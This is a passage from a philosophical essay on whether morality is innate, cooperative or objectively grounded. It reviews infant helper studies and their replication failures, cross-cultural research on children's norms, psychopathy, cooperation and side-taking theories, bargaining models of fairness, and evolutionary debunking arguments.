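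Approval rates varied much more than the order of the cases. Arutyunova and colleagues cite studies in which 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese participants thought it permissible to kill one person to save five in the classic trolley problem. The Nicaraguan villagers in *Small-scale utilitarianism* were unusually willing to accept such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues found less approval in countries where people have few opportunities to form new relationships. They suggest that people there are more careful not to alienate the partners they have, and that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a good impression.

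Two people can agree that pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever and still disagree about whether either is permissible. The shared ranking is therefore evidence that people notice the same features of an act, not that they agree on which acts are permissible.

Even the order may have exceptions. Arutyunova and colleagues used 30 stories to compare the moral judgments of 327 Russians and 332 people from Western, English-speaking countries. Both groups thought harm was worse when it was caused by acting rather than failing to act, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved touching the victim. But they also describe an earlier study in which rural Maya distinguished means from side effects but judged harmful actions and omissions to be about equally bad.

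Defenders of moral grammar can point out that children already distinguish means from side effects at age four or five, although parents seldom explain the difference. But by that age children have often seen people get into trouble for pushing and hitting, and much less often for causing harm indirectly. Adults in every society have had the same experience, which could explain much of the shared order without an inborn principle.

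### Helpers and hinderers

Researchers can reduce the influence of experience by studying younger children. In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. A second shape helped the climber by pushing it up, and a third hindered it by pushing it down. An experimenter then offered the infants these two shapes. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

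In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues suggested that the infants chose the helper simply because they liked seeing the climber bounce up and down when it reached the top. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber in the new version did not keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so the infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

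Other researchers have struggled to repeat the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, involved 37 laboratories on five continents and is reported by Lucca and colleagues (2025) in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed results from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what we would expect if they chose at random.

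This is strong evidence that the hill experiment does not produce anything like the effect reported in 2007, but weaker evidence that infants never prefer helpers. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who include Hamlin, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it is hard to tell whether the preference is absent, the hill scene is a poor way to detect it, or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, interfered.

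Hamlin's group has since had more success with a different scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants videos of a puppet that lost its ball. One puppet gave the ball back and another took it away, and the infants looked more at the one that gave it back. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that included failed replications and still found an overall preference for helpful characters. But when a puppet acted out of character once in five times and that act came first, the infants showed no preference for the more helpful puppet.

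The meaning of such a preference is also unclear. An infant may look longer at a puppet because the puppet is interesting or confusing. Even an infant who understands the scene may not be evaluating anyone's character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that infants may treat help as a sign that two characters are close. An infant could make this inference without thinking that helping is good.

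Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, extend these doubts to most of the evidence for an innate moral core. They find problems with either replication or interpretation in studies of empathy, fairness, aggression and several other topics. They think the first clear moral behaviour appears at about 18 to 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves and can understand that someone else is sad even when they are not sad themselves. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, also deny that infants judge acts to be right or wrong, but they reject the choice between "innate" and "learned" because genes and environment both contribute to every stage of development.

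If Ruffman and Kong are right, nativists lose some of their most striking evidence, but nativism could still be true, because innate traits can appear years after birth, as adult teeth do. Even if babies did show a preference at six months, that wouldn't prove it was innate, since helpful people would already have fed and comforted them for six months.

### How children acquire local norms

Older children can play games in which they lose something by sharing or being honest. *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies* (Amir, Ahl and colleagues, 2026) studied 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador, who live by hunting and growing food. The researchers also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same five societies what people ought to do.

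In the fairness game, for example, a child could accept or reject an uneven division of sweets with another child. Younger children in all five societies mostly did whatever got them more sweets. From about the age of eight, they behaved more as the adults around them said they should. In some places they increasingly rejected divisions that unfairly favored them. Shuar children focused on avoiding waste, and Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* explains that Shuar adults approved of this.

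The youngest children had mostly self-interest in common, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that children start with a common morality and culture modifies it later. But they may have known more than their behaviour showed, because children often recognised that they should be honest before they consistently were. Children and adults in all five societies also agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes, and Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* reports that they seemed to prefer forgiveness to punishment. However, only sweets were at stake, and people might be less forgiving if an accident deprived them of something as valuable as a cow.

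Children in different communities also seem to begin adopting the norms of the adults around them during the same period of childhood. ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) describes evidence for this from research led by Bailey House and Joan Silk, in which children and adults in eight societies chose between a generous and a selfish option. Generosity differed between communities.

Children can learn local norms quickly. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* found that, after briefly observing people in an unfamiliar social setting, children worked out how generous people there tended to be and predicted how they would behave in situations the children had not seen. The children also adjusted their own behaviour, but only in that setting. The researchers think humans may have evolved special abilities for learning and enforcing norms.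 If so, humans inherit an ability to learn morality from others, much as starlings inherit an ability to learn songs.

Some tendencies vary less. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) observed 336 children aged four to nine. Each child watched another play a marble game in which two things went wrong. Marbles spilled on the floor, where the player could easily pick them up, and a box would not open, and only the watching child knew how to open it. The table shows the estimated chance that a child would help, and the chance that a child would both explain how to open the box and try to open it.

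| Society | Helped with the box | Helped with the marbles | Explained and tried to open the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≠Akhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 85% | 70% | 10% |
| German | 85% | 62% | 34% |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 75% | 45% | 12% |
| Quechua (Bolivia) | 88% | 76% | 9% |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Wichí (Argentina) | 84% | 67% | 7% |

In every society, children helped more when the other child needed it more. As they got older, they became less likely to pick up the marbles but remained just as willing to help with the box. The clearest cultural difference was in how they helped. German children often gave explanations as well as help, perhaps because German parents give children a lot of verbal instruction.

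This is good evidence for a widespread tendency to help, but the children gave up almost nothing by helping, whereas being honest or fair in Amir's games could mean giving up sweets. Zeidler and colleagues say they still don't know why the children helped. The children may have thought they ought to, felt sorry for the other child, or just enjoyed solving the problem.

McAuliffe, Bangayan and Callaghan (2025) report in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing* that children in all six societies intervened against peers who shared unfairly, sometimes giving up their own rewards to do so. Children in Canada and the United States punished more when they didn't have to give anything up, while children in Uganda punished selfishness more when they did. Opposition to unfair sharing is the best candidate for shared moral content in these studies, though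 the children were old enough to have learned it.

### Brain injury and psychopathy

If moral judgment relied on a dedicated part of the brain, damage there might impair it while leaving other abilities intact. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues, including Hauser, Young and Cushman, reported on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. The patients were unusually willing to approve of sacrifices like pushing the man off the footbridge, but they judged cases like the switch much as other people did.

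These results partly support the bold version of moral grammar, which predicts that people with damaged emotional responses will judge normally. The patients did so in many cases, but they gave different verdicts in cases where most people feel a strong aversion.

Prinz thinks moral judgments depend on emotions. He describes an experiment in which researchers hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a neutral word such as "often". The participants judged characters in stories more harshly when the word appeared, even some characters whom other participants had praised. He also cites James Blair's 1995 research on how psychopaths view rules. Most people think that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair found that psychopaths did not draw this distinction, and Prinz takes this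 as evidence that they lack the emotions that moral judgment requires.

Later results complicate Blair's finding. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify those acts. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. Those with high scores may know which acts other people consider immoral without sharing the attitude, or Blair's participants may have had some reason to answer differently.

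A skill can depend on a particular part of the brain without being innate. A stroke can leave someone unable to read although they can still speak and even write. Yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for humans to have evolved an area for reading. Different people come to use much the same area when they learn to read because it is well suited to the task.

Injuries in early childhood don't settle the question either. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and reasoned poorly about moral problems, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults can often still explain what is right. The injuries may have destroyed an innate moral faculty or made it harder for the children to learn from other people's reactions.

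Nativists cannot show that moral knowledge is innate without explaining how genes produce it. *From action to ethics* criticises psychologists who claim, without citing current biology, that genes write a "first draft" of the infant's moral mind. It argues that such claims conflict with what is known about genes and brain development.

### What the genetic argument leaves open

Tooby and Cosmides may be right that complex machinery must be nearly universal, but people with the same machinery can still differ in ways that matter morally. One example is the difference between the sexes, which Yudkowsky himself treats as an exception. Men and women share almost all their genes but can develop somewhat different bodies and minds, with many people in between.

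Moral judgments show some sign of this. In Arutyunova and colleagues' study, men were more willing than women to sacrifice one person to save five, in both Russia and the West. The difference was small, and upbringing could explain it.

Natural selection can also maintain different types of people within one sex. Recall the two people who want some food worth 4, where the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. Suppose a share *p* of the population always fights for the food. The rest share it with one another but give it up to a fighter. A fighter can expect −3 against another fighter and 4 against a sharer, while a sharer can expect 0 and 2. They do equally well when

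−3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* = 2/5.

Fighters do better than sharers and become more common when they make up less than 40% of the population, but sharers do better when fighters exceed that level. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of each type depends on how common it is. Some researchers have suggested that psychopathy persists for this reason, since it is easier to exploit people when most of them are trustworthy.

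A defender of psychological unity can reply that the same balance would exist if everyone fought 40% of the time. And if there are two types of people, the difference between them has to be fairly simple, such as a gene that switches on machinery everyone has. This is a good defence of shared machinery, but a simple switch could still make one person care much less than another about a stranger's suffering, and the two might not reach the same moral conclusions however well informed they were.

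Many differences are also a matter of degree, since nearly everyone has some sympathy, loyalty and respect for authority. The first premise of the argument sets aside rare disorders, which could be grounds for leaving people at the extremes out of the supposed consensus. But we would need a reason to think they were disordered that did not depend on our disagreeing with their morals. Otherwise, we would be guaranteeing the consensus by excluding people who disagree.

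### Learning morality without a moral grammar

Critics of moral grammar also have to explain how children learn morality so reliably. Prinz thinks children can learn it with emotions and abilities that evolved for other purposes. People dislike seeing someone in pain, perhaps only because another person's distress is a sign of danger, like the sight of a snake. People also enjoy company and become attached to their friends, so they don't want their friends to be hurt. Since societies are unstable if people attack one another freely, it is not surprising that most have rules against some kinds of harm.

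Sterelny argued in a 2010 article that moral learning differs from language learning because adults give children so much help. They tell children stories about good and bad behaviour, comment on their quarrels and explain what they did wrong. So children don't have to work out morality from a few scattered examples, as Chomsky thinks they must with grammar.

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, criticises researchers on moral learning for a bias towards nativism and emphasises the power of general processes such as Bayesian inference, which means adjusting one's confidence in a hypothesis to fit the evidence. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues argue that children could use Bayesian inference to learn the distinction between actions and omissions. Suppose a child is considering two rules. One forbids causing harm, and the other forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent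 it. Under the second rule, perhaps half the misdeeds adults complained about would be failures to prevent harm. But the child hears five complaints, all about actions. This would be certain under the first rule, but would have a probability of only (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, under the second. The evidence therefore favours the first rule by 32 to 1, although nobody has mentioned omissions.

This seriously challenges the poverty of the stimulus argument, because it shows how children could learn a distinction that adults never state. It could also explain why rural Maya treat omissions differently, if adults there complain about them more. But the child in the example already has the two rules in mind. A nativist can ask where those rules came from, and why the child doesn't consider other rules, such as one about harm on Tuesdays.

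*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* says that a central issue between the two sides is whether children learn morality with a mechanism specific to morality. It also says that extending universal moral grammar to infants' sense of fairness would take more theoretical work. Even the concepts the grammar is supposed to supply, such as intention, might come from children's general understanding of other people.

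Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, see little evidence that morality has principles and parameters, but they think children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must somehow be prepared for it. Their view fits the studies of older children, who learn very different norms at similar ages. It only partly supports the argument from shared psychology, because brains prepared to learn moral rules may still be able to learn conflicting ones.

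### Can errors hide a shared morality?

Defenders of moral grammar can reply that people's judgments are an imperfect guide to the principles in their minds. Linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from how well the speaker uses it (performance). "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" follows the same rule as "The mouse the cat caught escaped", but most people think it is nonsense because it is hard to keep track of three animals at once. Similarly, people might share moral principles but apply them badly because they are tired, prejudiced or thinking of their own interests.

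Some moral disagreements probably are like this. Someone who excuses a friend for an act they would condemn in a stranger may be misapplying a principle they accept. We can test this by describing the act without saying who did it. Similarly, in Amir's study, the behaviour of children who knew they should be honest did not always reflect that knowledge.

But this does not explain the differences between the adults in that study. When Shuar adults said that people should avoid waste, they were not failing to live up to their own norm about sharing. It also does not explain the Mayan judgments about omissions well. The same people distinguished means from side effects, so they were probably not just confused by the stories.

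A nativist could say instead that these are local settings of a universal principle, but a theory that allows for both errors and local settings could explain away any judgment that did not fit it. To avoid this, nativists would have to say in advance which conditions cause errors and predict that people's judgments will converge when those conditions are removed.

Researchers could also test whether some rules are harder to learn than others by teaching children the rules of two invented societies. One society would consider it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, and the other would do the opposite. If children have an inborn principle that harm as a means is worse, they should find the second society's rules harder to learn from the same number of examples. The test would work best with very young children, since older ones might find the first society's rules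 easier just because they resemble rules they already know.

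## Is morality only about cooperation, and is cooperation always good?

The argument from cooperation can succeed even if no moral rule is innate, because people could have worked out for themselves which rules help them live together. But its fourth step, which identifies moral facts with facts about stable cooperation, is doubtful if some moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation, or if people can cooperate stably and still do wrong.

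### Sex, corpses, cows and kidneys

In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, Bloom objects that Curry would have to show both that people moralise cooperation and that they moralise nothing else. Bloom doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one, and he thinks people everywhere have moral views about sex. When people are outraged that a man had sex with a pig, they aren't objecting that he is a bad cooperator. Bloom's simplest example is that people anywhere in the world would hold you to account for punching a stranger in the face. He suspects that the rule against hitting is closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for property.

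Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two psychologists who also commented on the article, add examples of rules that seem to leave people worse off. They argue that India's ban on killing cows has led to overgrazing, so that both people and cattle starve. Bans on selling kidneys prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. Some opponents of kidney sales have concerns about cooperation, such as that buyers would exploit the poor or that fewer people would donate. But Smith and Kurzban think these fears are exaggerated and that the opposition actually stems from a belief that the body is sacred.

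Smith and Kurzban also point to people who refuse to kill one person to save five. Saving five lives looks like the larger benefit, so a morality designed for cooperation should recommend killing the one. In one study, people said they were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they judged the two acts equally wrong. Smith and Kurzban conclude that the urge to help relatives conflicts with the moral rule against killing.

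Curry and colleagues explain Bloom's punch, like other harms, by its effect on cooperation, and add that people will regard some harm between competitors, such as rivals in love, as neither good nor bad. This explanation works fairly well for the punch, since strangers can't live near each other without a truce. It is harder to apply to Harman's example of youths setting fire to a cat, because a cat is not a party to any truce. Curry could say that people condemn the youths because cruel people make dangerous neighbours, but many people would say their concern is for the cat.

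Curry and colleagues say that people moralise disgust only when doing so helps solve a cooperation problem. A rotting corpse can spread disease, so a rule about corpses protects everyone. But that doesn't explain why someone would be angry if a neighbour threw their mother's ashes in the bin.

They offer an explanation of sexual morality from each of their seven kinds of cooperation. Incest harms relatives, for example, and infidelity breaks an exchange of promises. They suggest that bestiality is shameful because it implies that a man can't attract a partner, and that some societies have treated rape as a kind of theft. The last suggestion may explain why a society would see rape as an offence against a husband, but not why people think the rapist has wronged the woman.

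According to Curry and colleagues, Hindus may protect cows because they see cows as family, as a badge of group identity, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Kidney sales are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so our moral rules may misfire there. People also follow rules instead of calculating the result of every act, so a rule against killing can support cooperation in general even if it gives a bad result in a trolley problem.

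### What could count against the theory

Curry and colleagues can appeal to seven kinds of cooperation, and also to misfires and side effects, so it is hard to think of a moral rule they could not explain. For example, they proposed four explanations of the cow taboo before anyone had tested one.

But such explanations can be tested one at a time. If Hindus protected cows out of gratitude for milk and ploughing, we would expect them to protect water buffalo just as strongly, and they generally don't. Curry and colleagues accept that moral rules sometimes go wrong. They say the real question is whether the rules go wrong in the ways we would expect of strategies for cooperation, and they leave that question to future research.

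Other parts of the theory are easier to test, as the survey of 60 societies showed. Curry and colleagues also expect that, if at least some of the mechanisms behind morality are innate, each of the seven kinds of moral value will be moderately heritable and depend on distinct brain structures. But these are tests of whether people think cooperation is good, and none of them could show that morality contains nothing else.

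Bloom's examples do little to weaken the first three steps of the argument from cooperation, but they are a bigger problem for the fourth. If throwing away the ashes is really wrong, and this has nothing to do with cooperation, then at least one moral fact is not a fact about cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that it isn't really wrong unless a rule about ashes belongs to a near-optimal package. That reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgment that many people are surer of than they are of any theory about cooperation.

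### Moral judgment as a way to choose sides

DeScioli and Kurzban's rival theory is that people evolved to make moral judgments because this helped them take sides in disputes. DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, begins by imagining you alone on a desert island with a huge man who demands your food. Telling him that threats are wrong won't help. If there are fifty people on the island, a moral argument might bring dozens of them to your defence, but this raises the question of why they would care who is right.

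Suppose two of the fifty quarrel and the other 48 have to choose a side. They could all back whoever has the higher status, which would end the quarrel quickly, but high-status people would learn that they can exploit everyone else. Or they could each back their own friends. If the friendships divide evenly, a squabble between two people becomes a fight of 25 against 25. DeScioli thinks moral judgment avoids both problems. If everyone sides against whoever acted more wrongly, they all end up on the same side, and the same person doesn't always win.

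When two people quarrel over food, a rule against stealing might condemn one of them and a rule against refusing to share might condemn the other. Either rule would put the bystanders on the same side if they all accepted it. A rule can therefore do this even if it makes nearly everyone worse off, as Smith and Kurzban think the ban on killing cows does.

DeScioli also uses the theory to explain why people judge actions more than results. If bystanders judged by results, they would have to agree on what was best for everyone, and each might favour their own friends. They can more easily agree that someone lied or killed. On this view, people refuse to kill one to save five because the moral sense evolved to identify forbidden acts, regardless of their results. DeScioli adds that people who punish wrongdoers usually want retribution more than deterrence. If punishment had evolved to protect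 cooperation, he argues, people should care more about whether it prevents further harm.

The theory's main weakness is in explaining why societies agree so much. If almost any shared rule would do, it is surprising that people in 60 societies approved so consistently of the same seven kinds of behaviour. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* describes a possible answer. People compete over which rules their society adopts, and a rule such as "do not kill" is easily adopted because most people would want it even if they didn't know what their own position in society would be. This is reasonable, but it moves the theory closer to Curry's, because the rules that most people would want are likely to be the ones that help them live together.

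The theory has some experimental support. *Standing on principle* (2026) reports seven experiments in which someone had to take sides in a conflict between a friend and an acquaintance. Participants excused the person for opposing the friend if the friend had violated the person's own moral principles, but not if the person had other motives, even altruistic ones. This fits the idea that morality gives people an acceptable reason to abandon their allies. However, it made no difference whether other people thought the friend was in the wrong. This is a slight problem for the theory, which holds that the point of moral judgment is to end up on the same side as everyone else.

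*The Moral Sword* (2025) concludes that moral judgment is closely tied to aggression and that we confuse it with benevolence. Someone who feels benevolent towards a thief may want to help him find a job, while someone who condemns him may want him to suffer. *The Moral Sword* calls condemnation a gamble, because it may lead a crowd to punish an innocent person or make two factions hate each other more. On this view, moral judgment does what it evolved to do even in a witch-hunt, because it unites the bystanders whether or not the victim has done anything wrong.

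Curry and DeScioli disagree less than this suggests. Bystanders who need to pick the same side have a coordination problem, and Curry counts solutions to coordination problems as cooperation. DeScioli also accepts that cooperation explains much of how people behave, so side-taking may be needed only to explain their moral judgments. If side-taking does explain those judgments, that would be a problem for Sterelny and Fraser, whose view requires moral judgments to be sensitive to what makes cooperation work, not just to what other bystanders will condemn.

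### Robbers, armies and castes

Four bank robbers may keep every promise they make to each other and divide the money fairly. Curry and colleagues answer that the robbers still undermine a larger cooperation, which is easy to identify in this case. The robbers want banks, roads and shops to keep working, and these would not work if everyone robbed banks.

A conquering army is a harder case. Say 10,000 soldiers seize a town of 2,000 people. The soldiers are brave, loyal and obedient, and they share the plunder fairly, so they display most of the virtues on Curry's list. If the larger cooperation is the one with more people, the army's is larger than the town's. We could say instead that soldiers and townspeople would gain more in total by trading peacefully. This gives the right verdict, but only because we have decided that the townspeople's losses count as much as the soldiers' gains, and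 the soldiers can cooperate well with one another without accepting that.

Curry's theory may describe quite well how people think about the army. He and his colleagues expect people to regard some harm between groups as morally neutral. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) argues that coalitions evolved mainly to give their members more power in conflicts with outsiders, and that people can see even violence as justified if it upholds the norms of their family, religion or nation. But if the soldiers and their families approve of the conquest, explaining their approval doesn't give us a reason to think they are wrong.

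Cooperation can harm people who take part in it, as in a caste order. Each caste does its own work, everyone depends on the others, and the arrangement can last for centuries even though the lowest caste does the worst jobs for the least reward. Curry and colleagues mention "unclean" castes as an example of how people moralise disgust, here to avoid those of low status. They explain this attitude without defending it. But if avoiding low castes helps to solve a problem of cooperation, someone who identifies morality with such solutions needs another reason to call that avoidance wrong.

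The best cooperation-based objection to caste is that it prevents wider cooperation. A gifted child from the lowest caste might otherwise have become a doctor, and everyone would have gained. This is a good argument against many caste orders, but it makes the wrongness of caste depend on wasted talent. If an economist proved that some caste order was extremely productive, few of its critics would then accept it.

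### Dividing 100 from unequal positions

People at the bottom of a caste order may accept terrible terms because refusing would leave them even worse off. We can use bargaining theory to work out how much this difference matters.

Suppose Nora and Tom can produce 100 together. If neither could produce anything alone, the Nash solution would be 50 each, as with the two foragers. Now suppose Nora can get 60 by herself, while Tom still gets nothing. If Nora's share is *x*, she gains *x* − 60 from the agreement and Tom gains 100 − *x*, so the Nash product is (*x* − 60)(100 − *x*).

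| Nora and Tom receive | Gains over working alone | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0 and 40 | 0 |
| 70 and 30 | 10 and 30 | 300 |
| 80 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 400 |
| 90 and 10 | 30 and 10 | 300 |

An equal split is no longer possible, because Nora would lose 10 by accepting it. Working together produces 40 more than Nora can get alone, and the Nash solution gives each of them half of that gain, so Nora ends up with 80 and Tom with 20.

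Nora and Tom would both rather accept this division than work alone, but the same is true of 65 and 35 or 95 and 5, so stability does not single out 80 and 20. At 80 and 20, both people benefit equally from working together, which is a kind of fairness. However, the calculation starts from Nora's 60, and the result is the same whether she spent years learning a trade that Tom could also have learned or her grandfather drove Tom's family off their land.

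The same is true if Nora's advantage comes from a threat. Suppose she will burn down Tom's barn if they don't agree, which would leave him with −20. An agreement is now worth 60 more than no agreement, since 100 − 60 + 20 = 60. Each gains 30, so Nora gets 90 and Tom gets 10. Nora gets 10 more than she would have without the threat, even though she never carries it out.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed a more extreme case in 1954. Luke plays the piano and his neighbour Matthew plays the trumpet, and they disturb each other if they play at the same time. Luke hates the clash so much that he prefers evenings when only Matthew plays to evenings when both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution gives Luke 1/14 of the time and Matthew 13/14. Luke hardly seems to deserve so little because he minds the clash more.

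In a passage quoted by Otsuka (2025) in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls says the conditions of a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. The bargaining model behind Curry and colleagues' account of fairness keeps these advantages, since it gives larger shares to people with more power.

Most people's judgments seem to agree with Rawls in some situations and with the bargaining model in others. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports a study of 6,304 people in nine countries, who said how two other people should divide a fixed amount. When the division required an agreement, participants thought it morally best to give more to the person with more bargaining power, and bargaining theory predicted their answers very precisely. When the money was a donation, they favoured equality or the worse-off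 person. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) explains that existing inequalities don't give anyone bargaining power when a donor decides.

If a donor gave Nora and Tom 100 to share when she already had 60 and he had nothing, giving her 20 and him 80 would make them equal. This is the reverse of the bargain, in which she gets 80 and he gets 20. People who accept both answers can think the bargain is fair without thinking that Nora ought to be so much richer than Tom.

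Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, found a similar pattern in everyday situations. In one of their stories, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Across five experiments with 3,025 Americans, participants generally thought it more appropriate for someone in Sam's position to ask the other to do the unpleasant job than the reverse. But Frank also has more to gain, so participants may have thought that whoever benefits more should do more of the work. The size of the bargaining advantage also made no apparent difference, whereas in the Nash solution Nora's share depends on exactly how much she can get alone.

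These studies are good evidence that bargaining power affects what people consider fair, but they don't show that Tom has no complaint. If Nora's family stole the land, many people would say that Tom should get more than the 20 he was willing to accept. They would be using a standard that the bargaining model does not contain.

### Moral assumptions in theories of morality's origin

Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, argues that nobody can explain how morality evolved without first making a controversial assumption about what morality is. She compares such explanations to the claim that living in a certain city harms people's well-being. Researchers can test that claim only after deciding whether well-being means feeling happy, being satisfied with your life or flourishing. That is partly a decision about what is valuable, so the claim is less purely factual than it sounds. Philosophers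 call such statements "mixed claims".

The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality to the attachment between mammals and their young. Kitcher traces it to early humans who discussed rules around a campfire to correct failures of altruism, and Tomasello to foragers who came to see their partners as equally deserving. Hufendiek points out that Kitcher could accept everything Churchland says about how caring evolved but would call it a precursor of morality, because he thinks people act morally only if they act for the right kind of reason. Hufendiek thinks Churchland's account favours an ethics of care, while Kitcher's and Tomasello's favour equality.

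These assumptions can make an argument circular. Kitcher's test of moral progress seems to rest on the claim that the original function of ethics was to correct failures of altruism. But people around a campfire presumably did many things, and Hufendiek argues that Kitcher could pick out correcting these failures as the beginning of ethics only if he already assumed that this is what ethics is for.

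Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by studying which rules ordinary people consider moral. Elliot Turiel found that children as young as three or four treat rules against harm and unfairness as independent of authority, unlike rules of etiquette. But people in many other cultures distinguish moral rules from other rules differently, so Hufendiek thinks that a definition based on harm and fairness reflects the values of Western liberals. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell exclude purity and authority from the core of morality because, they argue, these became norms only in the last few thousand years. Hufendiek replies that there is little evidence for this and that the conclusion suits people who already favour equality.

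A defender of Curry could reply that scientists often improve a definition as they learn more. Biologists, for example, had good reasons to stop counting whales as fish. Perhaps "solutions to problems of cooperation" will turn out to be the natural category behind our untidy use of the word "moral". Hufendiek accepts that researchers may one day find such a category but doesn't think they have yet. In the meantime, she recommends that they state their moral assumptions openly and look for results that hold under several definitions. She thinks most theories of morality include avoiding harm and being fair, and that the real disputes are about how to rank these values and whether to add others, such as purity.

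Curry's own theory includes a mixed claim. In their reply to Wong, Curry and colleagues wrote that the difference between cooperative and uncooperative goals allows us to tell morally good ways of living from bad ones. The records from 60 societies are evidence that people approve of cooperation, but not that cooperation makes a way of living good. Someone born into the lowest caste could accept everything in those records and still deny that cooperation makes a way of living good.

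## Does agreement in moral intuition show that anything is objectively right?

Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to betray a friend who has helped them. For most people this is a moral intuition, meaning that it simply seems true and they don't infer it from their other beliefs. When many people share a memory or a perception, we usually take that as a sign that they are right. Realists may want to treat shared moral intuitions the same way, but whether they can depends on why people agree.

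### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose twenty people saw a car drive through a crossroads, and each is right 60% of the time about whether the light was red. If it was red, the chance that a given witness will say so is 0.6. If it wasn't, the chance is 0.4. One report of a red light therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If all twenty report a red light, and each formed an opinion independently, the odds rise by a factor of

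1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300.

Someone who was 50% sure of red at the start should now be more than 99.9% sure. But if nineteen of the witnesses are only repeating what the twentieth told them, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and that person should be just 60% sure.

We can apply this to the 60 societies, from six regions, that Curry and colleagues studied, assuming that each society is right about a moral question 60% of the time. If all 60 reached the same answer independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that it is right by about 37 billion. If the societies in each region had copied one ancestor, the factor would be 1.5⁶, or about 11. If all 60 had inherited the answer from a single source, it would be 1.5.

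Even the last figure assumes that the source was better than chance. Joyce and Street think natural selection would have given us much the same moral intuitions whether or not they were true. If they are right, each person's intuition multiplies the odds that it is true by 1, so even the agreement of eight billion people would leave those odds unchanged.

People can agree because they share an illusion. In a famous drawing, two lines have the same length, but most people see the one with inward-pointing arrowheads as longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads. Asking more people doesn't reveal the error, because their visual systems make the same mistake, but measuring the lines with a ruler does. When people agree that there is a table in the room, their agreement is better evidence, because they see it from different angles, can touch and measure it, and would stop agreeing if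 someone took it away.

Artiga points out in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that our eyes evolved too, so an evolutionary origin doesn't by itself make a belief unreliable. But we can use a ruler to check whether two lines that look unequal really are, and nobody has found a comparable way to check moral intuitions. We can test one intuition against others, but they may all come from the same source. Realists therefore need some other reason to think that moral intuitions are more like seeing a table than like seeing two equal lines as unequal.

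### If survival is good

The philosopher David Enoch answers Street by looking for a third factor that would connect our moral beliefs to the moral truth without either having influenced the other. Similarly, two clocks can agree without affecting each other because somebody set them both by the same watch.

Enoch's third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. If survival is good, people who act on these beliefs tend to bring about something good, so many of the beliefs are likely to be true, even if no one ever detected a moral fact.

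Street replies that Enoch's assumption that survival is good is one of the beliefs in question. We would hold it whether or not it was true, because ancestors who thought otherwise left few descendants. Similarly, if a pill had given you all your beliefs about Napoleon, you couldn't check your belief about Waterloo against your belief about Austerlitz.

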